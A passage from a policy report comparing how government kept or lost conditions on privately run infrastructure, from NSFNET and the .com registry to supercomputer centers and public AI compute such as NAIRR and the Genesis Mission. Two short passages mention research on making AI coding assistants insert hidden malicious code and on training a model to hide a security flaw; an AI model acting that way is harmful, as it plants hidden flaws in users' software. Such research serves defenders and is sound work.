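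Moving the duty to the edges also works only if someone there accepts it. Kesan and Shah quote Steve Cross, whose institute housed the emergency response team, telling the Senate in 2000 that new versions of products kept appearing with the same types of flaws as the old ones. When the government privatized the network, it imposed no such duty on software makers. The engineers' argument did not justify that omission, though it was a good reason not to make the backbone responsible for passwords.

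The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 eventually gave copyright owners a law aimed at identifiable companies. It largely protects carriers that only pass data along from liability, while a company that hosts material must remove it after a valid complaint or risk losing its protection. Twenty years after NSFNET's backbone closed, the *2015 US Code* still contained the older clauses requiring NREN to protect copyright and have a way to charge for copyrighted material.

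### Inouye's reserved capacity

The public-service commitments began from a stronger position than the security promises. Eric Hood of the regional networks' association said that by March 1992 NSFNET connected about 35 percent of the country's four-year colleges, and that those colleges enrolled about 70 percent of four-year students. Hood asked Congress to keep paying to connect remote and underserved communities.

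The 1991 Act made NSF responsible for helping colleges and libraries that could not connect to the network with private help. NSF's grant program for colleges, together with similar programs at other agencies, connected a hundred or more institutions a year. The science office reported that no NREN money had been set aside for libraries, although nearly all research libraries and some others were already connected. The same clause covered both groups, so the difference between them came from the funding.

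In its 1993 call for bids, NSF also said the regional networks' duties included broadening the base of research and education users. But the grants paid only for connections between regions, so a regional network that wanted to reach a poor rural college had to find the money elsewhere.

In June 1994 Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii proposed a much broader guarantee. His bill would have required telecommunications networks to reserve up to 20 percent of their capacity for free noncommercial use by schools, libraries, local governments, nonprofits and similar bodies. The FCC had set a precedent in broadcasting in 1952, when it reserved television channels for education.

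Inouye chaired the Senate's communications subcommittee, but the proposal's chances depended on a larger rewrite of communications law. Telephone and cable companies had little reason to accept a plan that took capacity from them without payment. The rewrite's sponsor, Senator Ernest Hollings, abandoned it that September in the face of demands from the regional telephone companies and Republican leaders. Republicans won the Senate in November, so Inouye lost his chairmanship, and the law that Congress passed in 1996 reserved no capacity.

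Reserving capacity would also have been harder on the internet than in television. A whole television channel can be set aside, but packets from many internet users share the same line. On a T3 line, 20 percent would have been about 9 million bits per second. The reservation would have helped a school's traffic only when the line was full, and only on that carrier's part of the route. A school with no connection could not have used the reserved capacity at all, and for many schools and libraries the cost of connecting was the more immediate problem.

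### The school and library subsidy

Congress addressed that cost in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires carriers to give schools and libraries discounts on request. A fund reimburses the carriers. Companies that provide interstate telecommunications pay into the fund and usually pass the charge on to customers. The FCC set the details of the program, known as the E-rate, in 1997. Discounts ranged from 20 to 90 percent, with the largest for the poorest schools. The program could spend up to $2.25 billion a year, more than a hundred times the expected annual cost of NSF's 1993 awards.

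According to federal surveys, the share of public school classrooms with internet access rose from 14 percent in 1996 to 77 percent in 2000. The E-rate was only partly responsible, since access was already growing quickly before the first discounts. The program also attracted fraud. In 2004 a subsidiary of the electronics company NEC pleaded guilty to charges including rigging bids for E-rate projects and agreed to pay more than $20 million.

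The E-rate succeeded politically where Inouye's plan had failed, partly because carriers got paid for the service they provided. The program also did not depend on NSF or on who ran a particular backbone, so the discount still applied if a school changed providers or one carrier bought another.

A stated aim becomes an enforceable condition when a specific party is responsible for meeting it, others can check whether that party has done so, there is money to pay for it, and failure brings a penalty. The E-rate had all four. The law named the responsible carriers, schools could check the discount on their bills, the fund covered the discount, and the FCC could fine carriers that did not contribute. The 1987 and 1989 security promises had none of these. The access-point managers' security duty came closer, because the managers were named as responsible, received NSF money and could lose it,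 but NSF let them define compliance for themselves.

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools and libraries that take E-rate discounts for internet access to certify that they filter obscene images and other material harmful to children. A school that knowingly violates this certification must repay the discounts. Government can therefore attach a safety duty to a subsidy long after it has stopped running the network. The choice of measure matters, though, because checking that a school has a filter is easy but does not show how many harmful pages the filter misses or how many useful ones it blocks.

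## Domain names and supercomputer centers: two comparison cases

NSF also relied on private companies for other parts of its networking and computing program. Starting in 1993, Network Solutions registered internet domain names. General Atomics, a San Diego company known for defense and nuclear work, ran one of the supercomputer centers that NSF built its network to reach.

The US government still limits the wholesale price of a .com name by contract, and NSF still pays for research computing. Private operation alone therefore can't explain why the conditions on NSFNET lapsed.

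### The 1993 agreement on domain names

The domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A registry keeps the master list of names for one ending, such as .com. Each ending needs a single list because otherwise two companies could hold the same name. A registrar sells names to the public and enters them in the registry. Network Solutions was both the registry and the registrar for .com, .net and .org.

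NSF chose Network Solutions in an open competition in 1992. *Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1993) put the cost at about $4.2 million through September 1998, with NSF paying the company's costs plus a fixed fee. The company could not charge users without NSF's express approval, and any income from such charges had to go toward the project's costs, including those NSF was paying. At the end of the agreement, the company had to submit a report detailed enough for "a reasonably knowledgeable party" to replicate the work, with copies of its software and data if NSF asked for them. These terms were stricter than those ANS received for selling access to the backbone, and they would have helped NSF change operators.

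Nobody planned for the growth in domain names. When NSF asked for bids, 3,950 nonmilitary names existed, and people were registering about 229 a month. By September 1997 they were registering 125,000 a month, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's 1999 ruling on the fees, *Thomas v. Network Solutions, Inc.*

### The 1995 fee

In March 1995 SAIC, a technology conglomerate, bought Network Solutions. Kesan and Shah put the price at $3.9 million. Six months later NSF agreed to Network Solutions' request to charge for domain names. NSF's *Amendment No. 04* (1995) set the fee at $50 a year, with the first two years due at registration. Network Solutions kept $70 of each $100 as payment for its services, and the other $30 went into a fund for the "Intellectual Infrastructure" of the internet.

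The amendment also replaced the rule that fee income had to go toward the project's costs. NSF could still refuse a change in the fee, and it now required the company to publish figures on its performance. But nothing tied the company's 70 percent share to the cost of providing registration.

NSF had a good reason to charge for domain names. Demand had become 97 percent commercial, as NSF (1998) later explained, and had outgrown the agency's budget. The size of the fee is harder to defend. If every new customer paid, the 125,000 names registered in one month of 1997 would have brought Network Solutions $8.75 million, about twice the estimated cost of its entire original agreement. Its costs did not rise in proportion, because software handled over 90 percent of its business with new customers. Kesan and Shah describe the new arrangement as a franchise, in which a private company serves the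 public at a price the government regulates, and object that NSF granted it without competition.

The government required Network Solutions to put 30% of its fees into an infrastructure fund, but the fund achieved little. By March 1998 it held more than $45.5 million, none of it spent. At that split, the company would have kept roughly $106 million over the same period. NSF then ended the contributions, which cut the annual fee to $35.

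NSF also announced that it would neither renew the agreement nor seek new bids. The agency's inspector general had recommended in 1997 that the government keep both its oversight and its share of the fees. NSF replied that the commercialization of the internet gave it less reason to stay involved (Washington Post, 1997).

### What the courts decided

Customers sued NSF and Network Solutions over the fees. In April 1998 a district court ruled that the 30 percent share was an unconstitutional tax, because Congress had never authorized it. The ruling froze the fund, which then held about $62 million, according to Tech Monitor (1998). Within weeks Congress passed a law that approved the charge retroactively and gave the money to NSF for networking. The appeals court upheld that law in May 1999.

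The customers also argued that the company's own share was illegally high. A federal statute requires agencies to charge fair prices, based partly on the government's costs. But the D.C. Circuit held that the statute covered only services an agency provides. Congress had told NSF in 1992 to support access to computer networks but had never told it to register names. The judges noted that an agency cannot escape a statutory duty by hiring a company to perform it, but NSF had no statutory duty to register names.

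This is the clearest case in NSF's networking program of private operation removing a legal protection. If NSF had registered names itself, customers could at least have argued that the pricing statute applied. Network Solutions was bound only by its agreement with NSF, and NSF had just removed the link between prices and costs from that agreement.

### ICANN and the fight over .com

In July 1997 President Clinton directed the Department of Commerce to make the management of domain names private and competitive. NSF handed the agreement over to Commerce in September 1998. Two months later Commerce recognized a new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which was to set policy for the system.

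Congress had little to do with this. GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, found no law that explicitly required the government to oversee domain names. Commerce relied on its general power to promote trade. Jon Postel, the computer scientist who had kept the internet's address lists since its early days, was mainly responsible for choosing ICANN's first board. Kesan and Shah point out that ICANN, as a private body, did not have to follow the laws that open federal agencies' meetings and records to the public. It opened its board meetings only after Commerce pressed it to.

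Commerce also had to settle what Network Solutions could do once its agreement ended. In a July letter to Congress, the Department of Commerce (1999) wrote that the company believed it would then be free to charge whatever it liked, turn away competing registrars, and decide who could see its records. Commerce believed just as strongly that it could put the work out to bid.

The two sides were already arguing over the records. Whois, a public directory of who held each name, had been freely available for years. Early in 1999 Network Solutions restricted it and, according to Kesan and Shah, claimed it as its own customer list. The company wanted to hide each customer's registration date, which rival registrars could have used to see whose names were coming up for renewal. The government had paid for the start of this list and given the company the exclusive right to build it, but the 1993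 agreement had not prevented a dispute over who controlled it.

In September 1999 the parties compromised. Network Solutions accepted ICANN's role and let other registrars compete to sell .com names, but it kept its monopoly on the registry. It would charge each registrar $6 a year per name, compared with the $35 it had been charging the public for the whole service.

VeriSign, an internet security company, bought Network Solutions in 2000 for $21 billion. The government's agreement remained in force after the sale, and the Department of Commerce's *Amendment Number Twenty-Four (24)* named VeriSign as the party to it. NSF's terms for ANS had not included anything similar when America Online bought that network in 1995.

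In 2001 VeriSign agreed to give up .org and to let .net be put out to bid. In return it kept .com, with a presumptive right to renew. The other two domains suggest what competition might have done for .com. A nonprofit took over .org in 2003, and its names went on working, so a registry can change hands. When ICANN invited bids for .net in 2005, VeriSign won but cut its price from $6 to $4.25.

### What the .com contract preserved

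Today .com is the only domain ending whose operator has an agreement with the US government as well as one with ICANN. The government used its agreement most forcefully in 2012. ICANN and Verisign, which operates .com, had agreed on a contract allowing 7 percent price increases in four of the next six years. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that manages the government's agreement, asked why the increases were justified. It effectively overruled them, as the trade site Domain Name Wire recounts, and held the price at $7.85.

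With all four increases, the price would have reached about $10.29 by 2018. On more than 100 million names, the difference came to over $240 million a year. The public condition on the registry still had a substantial effect after a private company had run it for two decades.

The Department of Commerce gave up much of this power in *Amendment Thirty-Five (35)* (2018), which let Verisign and ICANN agree on .com price increases of up to 7 percent in each of the last four years of every six-year period. Commerce reasoned that country-code domains, newer domain endings and social media had made the market more dynamic. That is partly true for a new business choosing a name, but much less so for an established one, which would have to change its email addresses and every link to its website if it left .com.

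The amendment kept several other conditions. Verisign may not act as a registrar for .com, must run the registry without regard to the content of websites, and needs the government's approval to change the registry's security and performance specifications. Those specifications amount to a safety condition in a contract with a private operator, and they seem to have worked. NTIA's *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) credits Verisign with consistently reliable service while handling more than 300 billion queries a day, though Verisign has so much to lose that it would probably have kept .com running without the condition.

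The agreement now renews automatically every six years unless the government gives notice, and neither side can change it alone. Commerce had insisted in 1999 that it could give the work to someone else, but in 2018 it agreed that if the agreement ended, nothing in it would prevent Verisign from continuing to run .com under a contract with ICANN.

When the agreement came up for renewal in 2024, NTIA believed that lower prices would be in the public interest and spent several months trying to negotiate them, but Verisign did not agree. The government's main threat was to end the agreement, but that would have removed its price limit and the ban on Verisign acting as a registrar, so NTIA let the old terms continue.

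The price rose again on November 1, 2026, from $10.26 to $10.97. Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026) calculates that the price will reach $13.42 by the end of the current contract if Verisign takes every increase. Verisign's operating margin in 2025 was 68 percent.

The price of .com has risen about 40 percent since 2012, close to US inflation over the same period, so in that sense the government's price cap has worked. But the cap applies to the price rather than the profit, and registrars pay much more than it costs to run a registry. The American Economic Liberties Project's *A Call for .Com-petition* estimates that $13.45 would be more than triple a fair market price. The group campaigns against monopolies and based its estimate on Verisign's earnings, so the figure is one side's view, but Verisign's profit margin makes a large gap between the actual price and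 a fair one believable.

NTIA itself notes that resellers, and speculators who hold many names, add their own markups, so some of the benefit of a lower wholesale price would go to them instead of to people with websites.

The price of .net shows roughly how much the agreement still holds down the price of .com. Commerce released .net from the agreement years ago, so its price is limited only by ICANN's contract, which allows increases of 10 percent a year. In August Verisign (2026) announced that .net would rise from $10.91 to $12.00 in March 2027, nearly three times the price at which the company won the bidding in 2005. Over the same period, the price of .com has not quite doubled. The agreement has therefore probably kept .com cheaper than ICANN's contract alone would have, though a single round of bidding got .net a lower price than .com has had at any time since.

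### Why the computing centers stayed public

The supercomputer centers raised the opposite problem, because there was hardly a market to hand them to. The panel behind NSF's program, chaired by the mathematician Peter Lax, explained why in 1982. The *Lax report* found that the federal government was "the first and by far the largest customer for supercomputers", and that American manufacturers had neither the money nor the commercial motive to develop better ones alone. Businesses of every kind would soon want to send data across the country, but far fewer needed to simulate the weather or the folding of a protein.

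NSF funded five centers, at Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh, Princeton and San Diego. Private companies were involved from the start. General Atomics ran the San Diego center, and Westinghouse ran the one in Pittsburgh jointly with two universities.

The John von Neumann center in Princeton closed because it depended on a single manufacturer. Its main machine was an ETA10, made by a subsidiary of Control Data. In the spring of 1989, Control Data stopped making the line. That May, NSF renewed the other four centers for five years and put off a decision on Princeton, according to PR Newswire's *National Science Foundation Funding Keeps Supercomputer Centers At Leading Edge Of Technology* (1989).

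In October NSF said that its funding for Princeton would end the following September. *JvNC and NSF* (Saroff, 1989) relayed a letter to users from Doyle Knight, the center's director. The first official reason given in the letter was that the center's uniqueness had depended on the ETA10. The center had asked for $70 million over five years, which was about what each of the other centers received, based on the figure of roughly $14 million a year in Anderson's *Supercomputer Installations Gearing Up For Next Decade*.

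Princeton's users lost a machine and a staff that knew their work, but they could apply for time at the four remaining centers. NSF had promised researchers access to supercomputers, which it could provide without supporting any particular center.

In January 1995, three months before it shut down the backbone, NSF set up a task force on the future of the supercomputer centers. In *Need for supercomputer centers being reviewed*, Osuna (1995) listed phasing them out as an option. The task force instead concluded that researchers still needed them, and NSF built a new program on its recommendations. So within a year NSF faced the same choice about its network and its computers, and decided differently. By then several companies sold backbone service to anyone who could pay, but no comparable industry rented out supercomputers.

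Public allocation also matters more for computer time than for traffic on a network with capacity to spare, because a supercomputer hour given to one chemist is unavailable to anyone else. Someone has to decide who gets each hour, and a market would have favored whoever could pay most.

### San Diego changes operators

General Atomics had more control over the San Diego center than a typical contractor would. It held the cooperative agreement with NSF and employed the center's staff, although the center was on the campus of the University of California, San Diego. The university had no claim to technology developed there, according to HPCwire's *General Atomics, UCSD End Supercomputer Center Partnership* (1996).

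The partners split in March 1996, when they had to prepare a bid for NSF's new program. General Atomics wanted to be an equal partner, and the two couldn't agree on a director or on who would own the center's inventions. Each then planned a competing bid. Sid Karin, the center's founding director, who had resigned a few months earlier, took charge of the university's bid.

NSF did not have to take a side before the bids came in. General Atomics' agreement ran for another eighteen months, and NSF required the company to honor it. NSF also approved an interim director, arranged for a team to check that researchers would still get proper service, and told both sides that outside experts would review their proposals.

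The university won, and the center became part of it in 1997. The university still runs the center and now also has a role in the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to AI computing. The center passed from a company to a public university because an agreement ended on a fixed date and someone else was ready to do the work.

University operators could also lose their funding. Illinois led the other winning bid, but Cornell, which had run a center since 1985, lost its funding in the same competition.

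### Industrial partners and shared allocation

The centers also sold services to companies. Eastman Kodak became the Illinois center's first industrial partner in 1986, and manufacturers and drug companies followed. The partners paid for computer time and help from the center's staff. NSF had commercialized the centers without privatizing them, as it would with the backbone in 1990. This arrangement became permanent for the centers because the partners' payments added to NSF's funding but never came close to replacing it.

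The centers set aside free time for researchers, so researchers did not have to outbid these companies. At first, each center's own committee of scientists judged requests. In the 1990s the centers began reviewing the largest requests together, and two later programs, TeraGrid and then XSEDE, extended this joint review into a national system.

Its current version, called ACCESS, began in September 2022. A researcher at an American university applies once and receives credits to exchange for time on machines at many institutions. A small project needs little more than a short description, while a panel reviews the largest requests. Access is free but not guaranteed, because researchers often ask for more time than the machines can supply.

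Under this arrangement, open access depends little on who operates each machine. If a university loses its funding or replaces its supercomputer, researchers spend their credits elsewhere. No center can decide by itself to reserve the public share for its own faculty or industrial partners.

### Four differences from the backbone

| | NSFNET backbone | .com registry | Supercomputer centers |
|---|---|---|---|
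| Was there a market substitute? | Yes, by 1995 | For new names, partly; for established ones, hardly | Very little in 1995 |
| Who held title? | ANS owned the switches and leased the lines | Disputed in 1999 and never clearly settled | Varied; machines needed replacing every few years |
| Did the agreement come up for renewal? | NSF extended it, then let it end | Yes, but since 2018 it renews automatically | Yes, with open competition in 1997 |
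| Who could replace the operator? | NSF until 1995, then each customer for itself | ICANN, but only after a serious breach | NSF, at each renewal |

The best explanation for why the government stopped funding the backbone but kept funding the supercomputer centers is that only the backbone had a market substitute. This does not explain .com, where the Commerce Department also wanted competition but could create it only among the companies selling domain names.

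Legal ownership seems to have mattered less than one might expect. ANS owned the backbone's equipment, yet NSF moved its users to other networks within months. General Atomics lost the San Diego supercomputer center although it employed the staff. The valuable asset in .com was a list that everyone on the internet had agreed to consult. GAO could not determine whether handing over control of the root server, the computer at the top of the domain name system, would mean giving away government property. That question was never answered, and Verisign has kept .com because its contracts made the company so hard to remove.

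Renewal gave the government power only when another operator was available. NSF could be firm with General Atomics because a rival bidder already had a site and an experienced director. NTIA also had a renewal date, in 2024, but it had no way to replace Verisign. Verisign had to keep the old conditions but could refuse new ones.

The centers also had the advantage of continued NSF funding, so an operator that wanted the next grant had to satisfy the agency. Verisign, which runs .com, gets its money from registrars and none from the government. NSF had the stronger position with Network Solutions until September 1995, when it let customers' fees replace its own payments. It could have looked for other bidders before agreeing to that change. Until then the company still depended on NSF for its income, and it had sold for only $3.9 million a few months earlier.

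## Who runs public AI compute today, and on what conditions

The San Diego Supercomputer Center now leads operations for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that offers researchers and teachers computers, data and AI models. The government pays for some of the computers, and companies donate time on others.

A public AI compute program involves four roles: paying for the machines, owning them, operating them, and deciding which researchers may use them. The program may be called "public" whether a government fills all four roles or only one.

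Who operates the computer matters when a project could do harm. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computers to test whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. The work helps defenders, but it also produces a method of attack. If the researchers used a university's supercomputer, the university could enforce a rule on handling such code. If they used a company's donated cloud, only the company could see a violation as it happened, and the government would need an agreement to require the company to act.

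### The 2023 design

Congress ordered a plan for NAIRR in 2020, and a task force of experts from government, universities and private organizations spent eighteen months on it. Their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (NAIRR Task Force, 2023), split the four roles among several parties. Federal agencies would pay for most of the computing and choose the suppliers. Universities, federally funded laboratories and companies would provide and run the machines. A separate nongovernmental body, the Operating Entity, would coordinate them and set the procedures for allocating computing time.

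Agencies would generally hire the suppliers under contracts with "a set of common terms and conditions". The Operating Entity would set security standards for the suppliers' machines, check their service, and recommend when to drop one. The same security rules would therefore have applied to a university's supercomputer and a company's cloud, and a supplier that broke them would have risked losing federal money.

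The task force also wanted proposed projects to be reviewed for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The Operating Entity would write the criteria with advice from an ethics board. Users would have to take regular training on these subjects, and legally protected data would stay in a separate secure zone. These rules were better suited to catching a project that might expose medical records than one that produced malicious code, though the ethics board was also supposed to advise on "AI risks and blind spots".

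In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), Russell Wald, a policy director at the institute, welcomed the ethics board for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) because researchers need computing badly enough to accept conditions to get it. His colleague Jennifer King wanted more detail on how NAIRR would review what researchers produced with its computers, to keep them from building models that created privacy risks.

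Wald also thought the plan should have distinguished more clearly between federal machines and commercial clouds. The institute had found that subsidized cloud credits cost seven times as much as federal machines for computing in continuous use. He accepted that NAIRR might have to rely on cloud companies at first, but wanted it to shift toward federal machines later.

The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, with $750 million invested every two years to keep the machines up to date. The Operating Entity would need another $55 million to $65 million a year.

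Congress did not fund this plan. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported in September 2025 that Congress had not authorized a full-scale NAIRR either, despite support from both parties. A House bill would create a NAIRR steering body. Without such a law, NAIRR's conditions have come mainly from agency policies and each supplier's terms for taking part.

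### A pilot built on donations

NSF started a smaller version, the NAIRR pilot, in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but the pilot continued, and by September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects.

Federal officials govern the NAIRR Pilot, and no company runs the program as a whole. According to the pilot, a steering committee represents the agencies that contribute resources, and a program office of federal staff sets the policies on access and company participation.

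Companies run much of what the National AI Research Resource pilot offers. NSF lists their pledges, which include $20 million in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud and $30 million in support from NVIDIA, most of it computing time on NVIDIA's own cloud. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged one million hours on AI chips, enough to run about 114 chips continuously for a year.

Some donors also chose the subject of the research. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society. The private share of capacity cannot be calculated from the pledges, because NSF lists some in dollars, some in hours and some only as a number of projects.

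Time on the government-funded machines is also scarce. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a training presentation for applicants (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), lists five university systems with NVIDIA's H100 or related Grace Hopper chips. Together they have 1,360 of these chips, and NAIRR users share at least some of the systems with researchers from other programs.

The same presentation shows that donated capacity can easily become unavailable. In January 2026, two years after the pilot began, it marked three of the six listed clouds, those of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google, as "On Pause", meaning they were closed to new requests. Those of Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners remained open. The three companies may have delivered what they promised, since most pledges were for a fixed amount, but NSF's list contains no commitment to replace the paused clouds.

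### Who decides access to the pilot?

Researchers apply with a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee then matches successful projects to machines. Every supplier has a representative on that committee, so Microsoft takes part in deciding which projects use which resources. Dahan and colleagues describe no formal veto, but a company can block a project in practice because only it can open accounts on its cloud.

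An applicant who wants only government-funded resources can ask to keep the proposal hidden from the companies. A team planning to test a cloud company's own AI model for flaws might want to do this. The team would then have to give up the donated resources, which might include easy access to that model.

Companies have more say in what the pilot calls deep partnerships. *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), a notice from the University of Central Florida, describes one. Microsoft planned to support up to three projects, each with up to $3.5 million in credits to use by June 15, 2026. It welcomed any proposal but was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design.

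For its largest clusters in the general program, Microsoft gives preference to projects that can start immediately and keep the chips fully busy. This avoids wasting expensive machines, but it also favors experienced teams, although NAIRR's purpose is to help people who have lacked access to computing.

### Open results, but no test for harm

The NAIRR Pilot's clearest condition is openness. Its first call for proposals required that "all project results must be open and publishable". Applicants who expected to produce commercially valuable inventions had to make separate arrangements with a supplier. The January 2026 rules still require researchers to make their results openly available, and Microsoft's partnership included a similar requirement.

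This condition applies to researchers, not to the companies that run the cloud. NSF took the same approach in 1992, when it let company scientists use the NSFNET backbone for open research. NSF can check compliance fairly easily because it publishes the name of each project's leader and requires progress reports. But a cloud company can meet all its obligations to the pilot without publishing anything about how it runs its machines.

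The first call gave priority to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing models or making them harder to attack. By January 2026 the pilot had six focus areas, one of which combined AI for scientific discovery with interpretability, security and trust. Safety researchers could still apply, but they no longer had the same priority.

Even the original priority favored useful safety research without limiting the risks of other projects, so it was not a safety condition. In both versions, the reviewers' criteria cover a project's fit with the focus areas, its readiness, its technical approach, its need for computing and the team's experience, but not whether the project could cause harm. Under these criteria, reviewers would have judged the Louisiana proposal on whether the team could do the work, leaving any review of the risks to the university or whoever ran the machine.

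The rules are stricter for sensitive data. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the program that explores protected environments for data such as medical records. The risks of handling such data are familiar, and privacy laws already define much of what an operator must do.

### Whose terms bind a researcher on a donated cloud?

Researchers using donated cloud computing have to follow at least two sets of terms: NAIRR's rules for their proposal, reports and publications, and the supplier's rules for their account and what they may do with it.

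The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each resource has its own privacy and security arrangements and may have its own eligibility rules. The pilot therefore lacks the common terms that the task force wanted, at least in these areas. If the Louisiana team moved its work from a university machine to Azure, it would still have to publish, but its security arrangements could change.

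In some cases the company's terms contain the most specific safety rule. Meta offered to work with NAIRR researchers on its Llama models, "consistent with applicable model licenses". Those licenses come with a use policy that forbids, among other things, creating malicious code. A researcher who wanted to train Llama to hide a security flaw, to study how to detect it, would need to find out whether Meta considered that a violation. Meta wrote and interprets the rule, and can change it for future models without asking NSF.

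Company rules of this kind are useful, and some are stricter than anything NAIRR has written. But researchers face different rules on each service, and the government has no control over whether a company keeps its rules.

By contrast, ACCESS, the older system for sharing research computers, has one acceptable-use policy for both its own services and its suppliers' machines. Users accept it online before they start. NAIRR could copy this, though a large cloud company might be less willing than a university to adopt someone else's rules.

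The terms also determine what happens when the credits run out. Under one standard sponsorship offer, Microsoft disables the account once the customer reaches the spending limit or the end date. Under another, Microsoft converts the account to ordinary paid service, and the customer owes the charges. A researcher could lose access to unfinished work in the first case and get an unexpected bill in the second. Neither offer is specific to NAIRR, and it is unclear from the descriptions of Microsoft's donation which, if either, applies to NAIRR users.

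NAIRR users can also get commercial computing that isn't donated. ACCESS's *CloudBank* describes a service, run from San Diego, that gives researchers a dollar allowance to spend on cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. CloudBank tracks their use, charges it against the allowance and sends alerts about spending. If one company raises its prices or withdraws a service, a researcher can spend the rest of the allowance with another. Because the alerts cover only spending, a harmful project that stayed within its budget would not trigger one.

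### The operations center

NSF began to replace the pilot's temporary arrangements in September 2025. Its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for an operations center, under a cooperative agreement worth up to $35 million over up to five years. That is about $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the lowest figure the task force gave for its Operating Entity.

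Universities, nonprofits and companies could all bid for the operations center. NSF did not let bidders promise contributions of their own, a rule it has applied to most of its programs since 2011. A company therefore could not have won by offering a subsidy like the one IBM and MCI gave Merit's bid for the backbone.

The San Diego center won, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. Both centers belong to public universities. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reported the launch on September 2.

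The center will have far less control over NAIRR than ANS had over the backbone. It runs NAIRR's website, supports users, coordinates the suppliers and will gradually take over work from the pilot's separate teams. But NSF will not pay it to buy or operate the computers researchers use, or to choose which resources join NAIRR. Universities and companies will keep running their own machines.

NSF did give the center one task that could lead to a common safety condition, which is to establish "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources". If the center writes one standard for everyone, NAIRR will be closer to the 2023 design. But the center cannot easily enforce such a standard alone, because it does not select the suppliers or pay for donated clouds. NSF would have to be willing to turn down a donation from a company that refused the standard.

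Some of the task force's other protections are weaker or missing. The center must set up a forum for users, who will elect its chair and board. The center is not required to create an ethics board, though NSF may form an advisory board for the whole program.

NSF will monitor the center more closely than it monitored ANS. The center must give NSF a detailed plan after three months and an updated plan for measuring results after six. NSF will review the center's performance after two years, and continued funding depends partly on that review. NSF suggests measures such as the number of users, their spread across the country, patents, new companies and published papers. It does not suggest counting security incidents or cases of misuse, so the center could do well on all the suggested measures and still have a poor safety record.

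The agreement can last up to five years, and NSF may renew it for five more. If the center wants to replace any of the pilot's remaining teams, it must get NSF's approval and then phase in the change over at least six months. These requirements protect users as work moves into the center. Users would need similar protection if the work later moved to another operator.

NSF's 2022 terms for certain mid-scale projects already require award recipients to keep the right to transfer their contracts to a successor that NSF selects. With such a clause, a new operator could take over a contract for NAIRR's website without starting again. NSF's announcement of the San Diego award did not mention handover terms, safety terms or the final amount, so the announcement alone does not show whether the agreement includes them.

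In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program for state and regional AI hubs, in which local governments and universities will work with companies and philanthropies. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs, which may differ in how they divide the four roles.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's program is much larger. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to combine AI with the department's supercomputers and scientific data. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the government had committed more than $5 billion and selected its first 278 projects. More than 340 organizations had joined the mission's consortium, including 157 companies and 142 universities.

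The government owns most of the department's laboratories and has long hired private contractors to run them. A company that the University of Chicago set up runs Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a research nonprofit, jointly run Oak Ridge. The long-term contracts include detailed rules on security and safety, and the government can replace a contractor without moving the laboratory.

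Who pays for the machines has changed. In October 2025 the department announced two supercomputers for Oak Ridge with the chipmaker AMD and its partners, in a deal worth about $1 billion. An official told Reuters that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. The department also announced a system at Argonne with NVIDIA and Oracle that would have 100,000 of NVIDIA's chips, more than seventy times as many as the five newest university systems on NAIRR's list.

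Under such a deal, the government compensates the company partly with a share of the capacity. The announcements did not specify how large that share would be or what would happen to the machines when a partnership ended. Both points matter more here than for donated cloud computing, because a laboratory might come to depend on a machine that a company partly controls, and the company might want more of the hours as demand for AI computing grew.

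The executive order requires the department to meet federal standards for cybersecurity, classified information and supply chains. The department must also vet outside users, use standard agreements with its partners, and settle who owns any resulting inventions. These conditions mainly protect secrets and national security, and they give the department a basis for refusing access to risky users or partners.

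The mission is necessarily less open. According to Burt, its goals include designing weapons faster and detecting biological threats early. Some of this work could not comply with a rule like NAIRR's that all results must be publishable.

The Genesis Mission also accepts donations like those NAIRR receives. In July 2026 Microsoft pledged $60 million, with $40 million for cloud and AI credits over three years and the rest for engineering and other support. Burt called the sum "a mere drop in the bucket", and it is only about 1 percent of the federal commitment. The department could lose these credits without much damage to the program, but losing a shared supercomputer would be serious.

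### California and New York

SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which the state has not yet built. A 14-member consortium, including academics, labor representatives and technology experts, is to design it, and the state's Government Operations Agency must send the legislature a report by January 1, 2027. The provision takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

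The law requires CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform". It does not specify the owner, but the consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California. If that happens, the university may accept private donations. The consortium must also describe any proposed partnership with a company and show that it is consistent with these requirements. California could therefore let a company help pay for CalCompute, but would have trouble justifying merely renting time on the company's cloud.

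The safety provisions are less precise. CalCompute's framework must advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but this is a goal for the designers and not yet a duty on an operator. Under the law, the consortium is to recommend how to choose users and projects, which will be the first chance to add a review of risky research.

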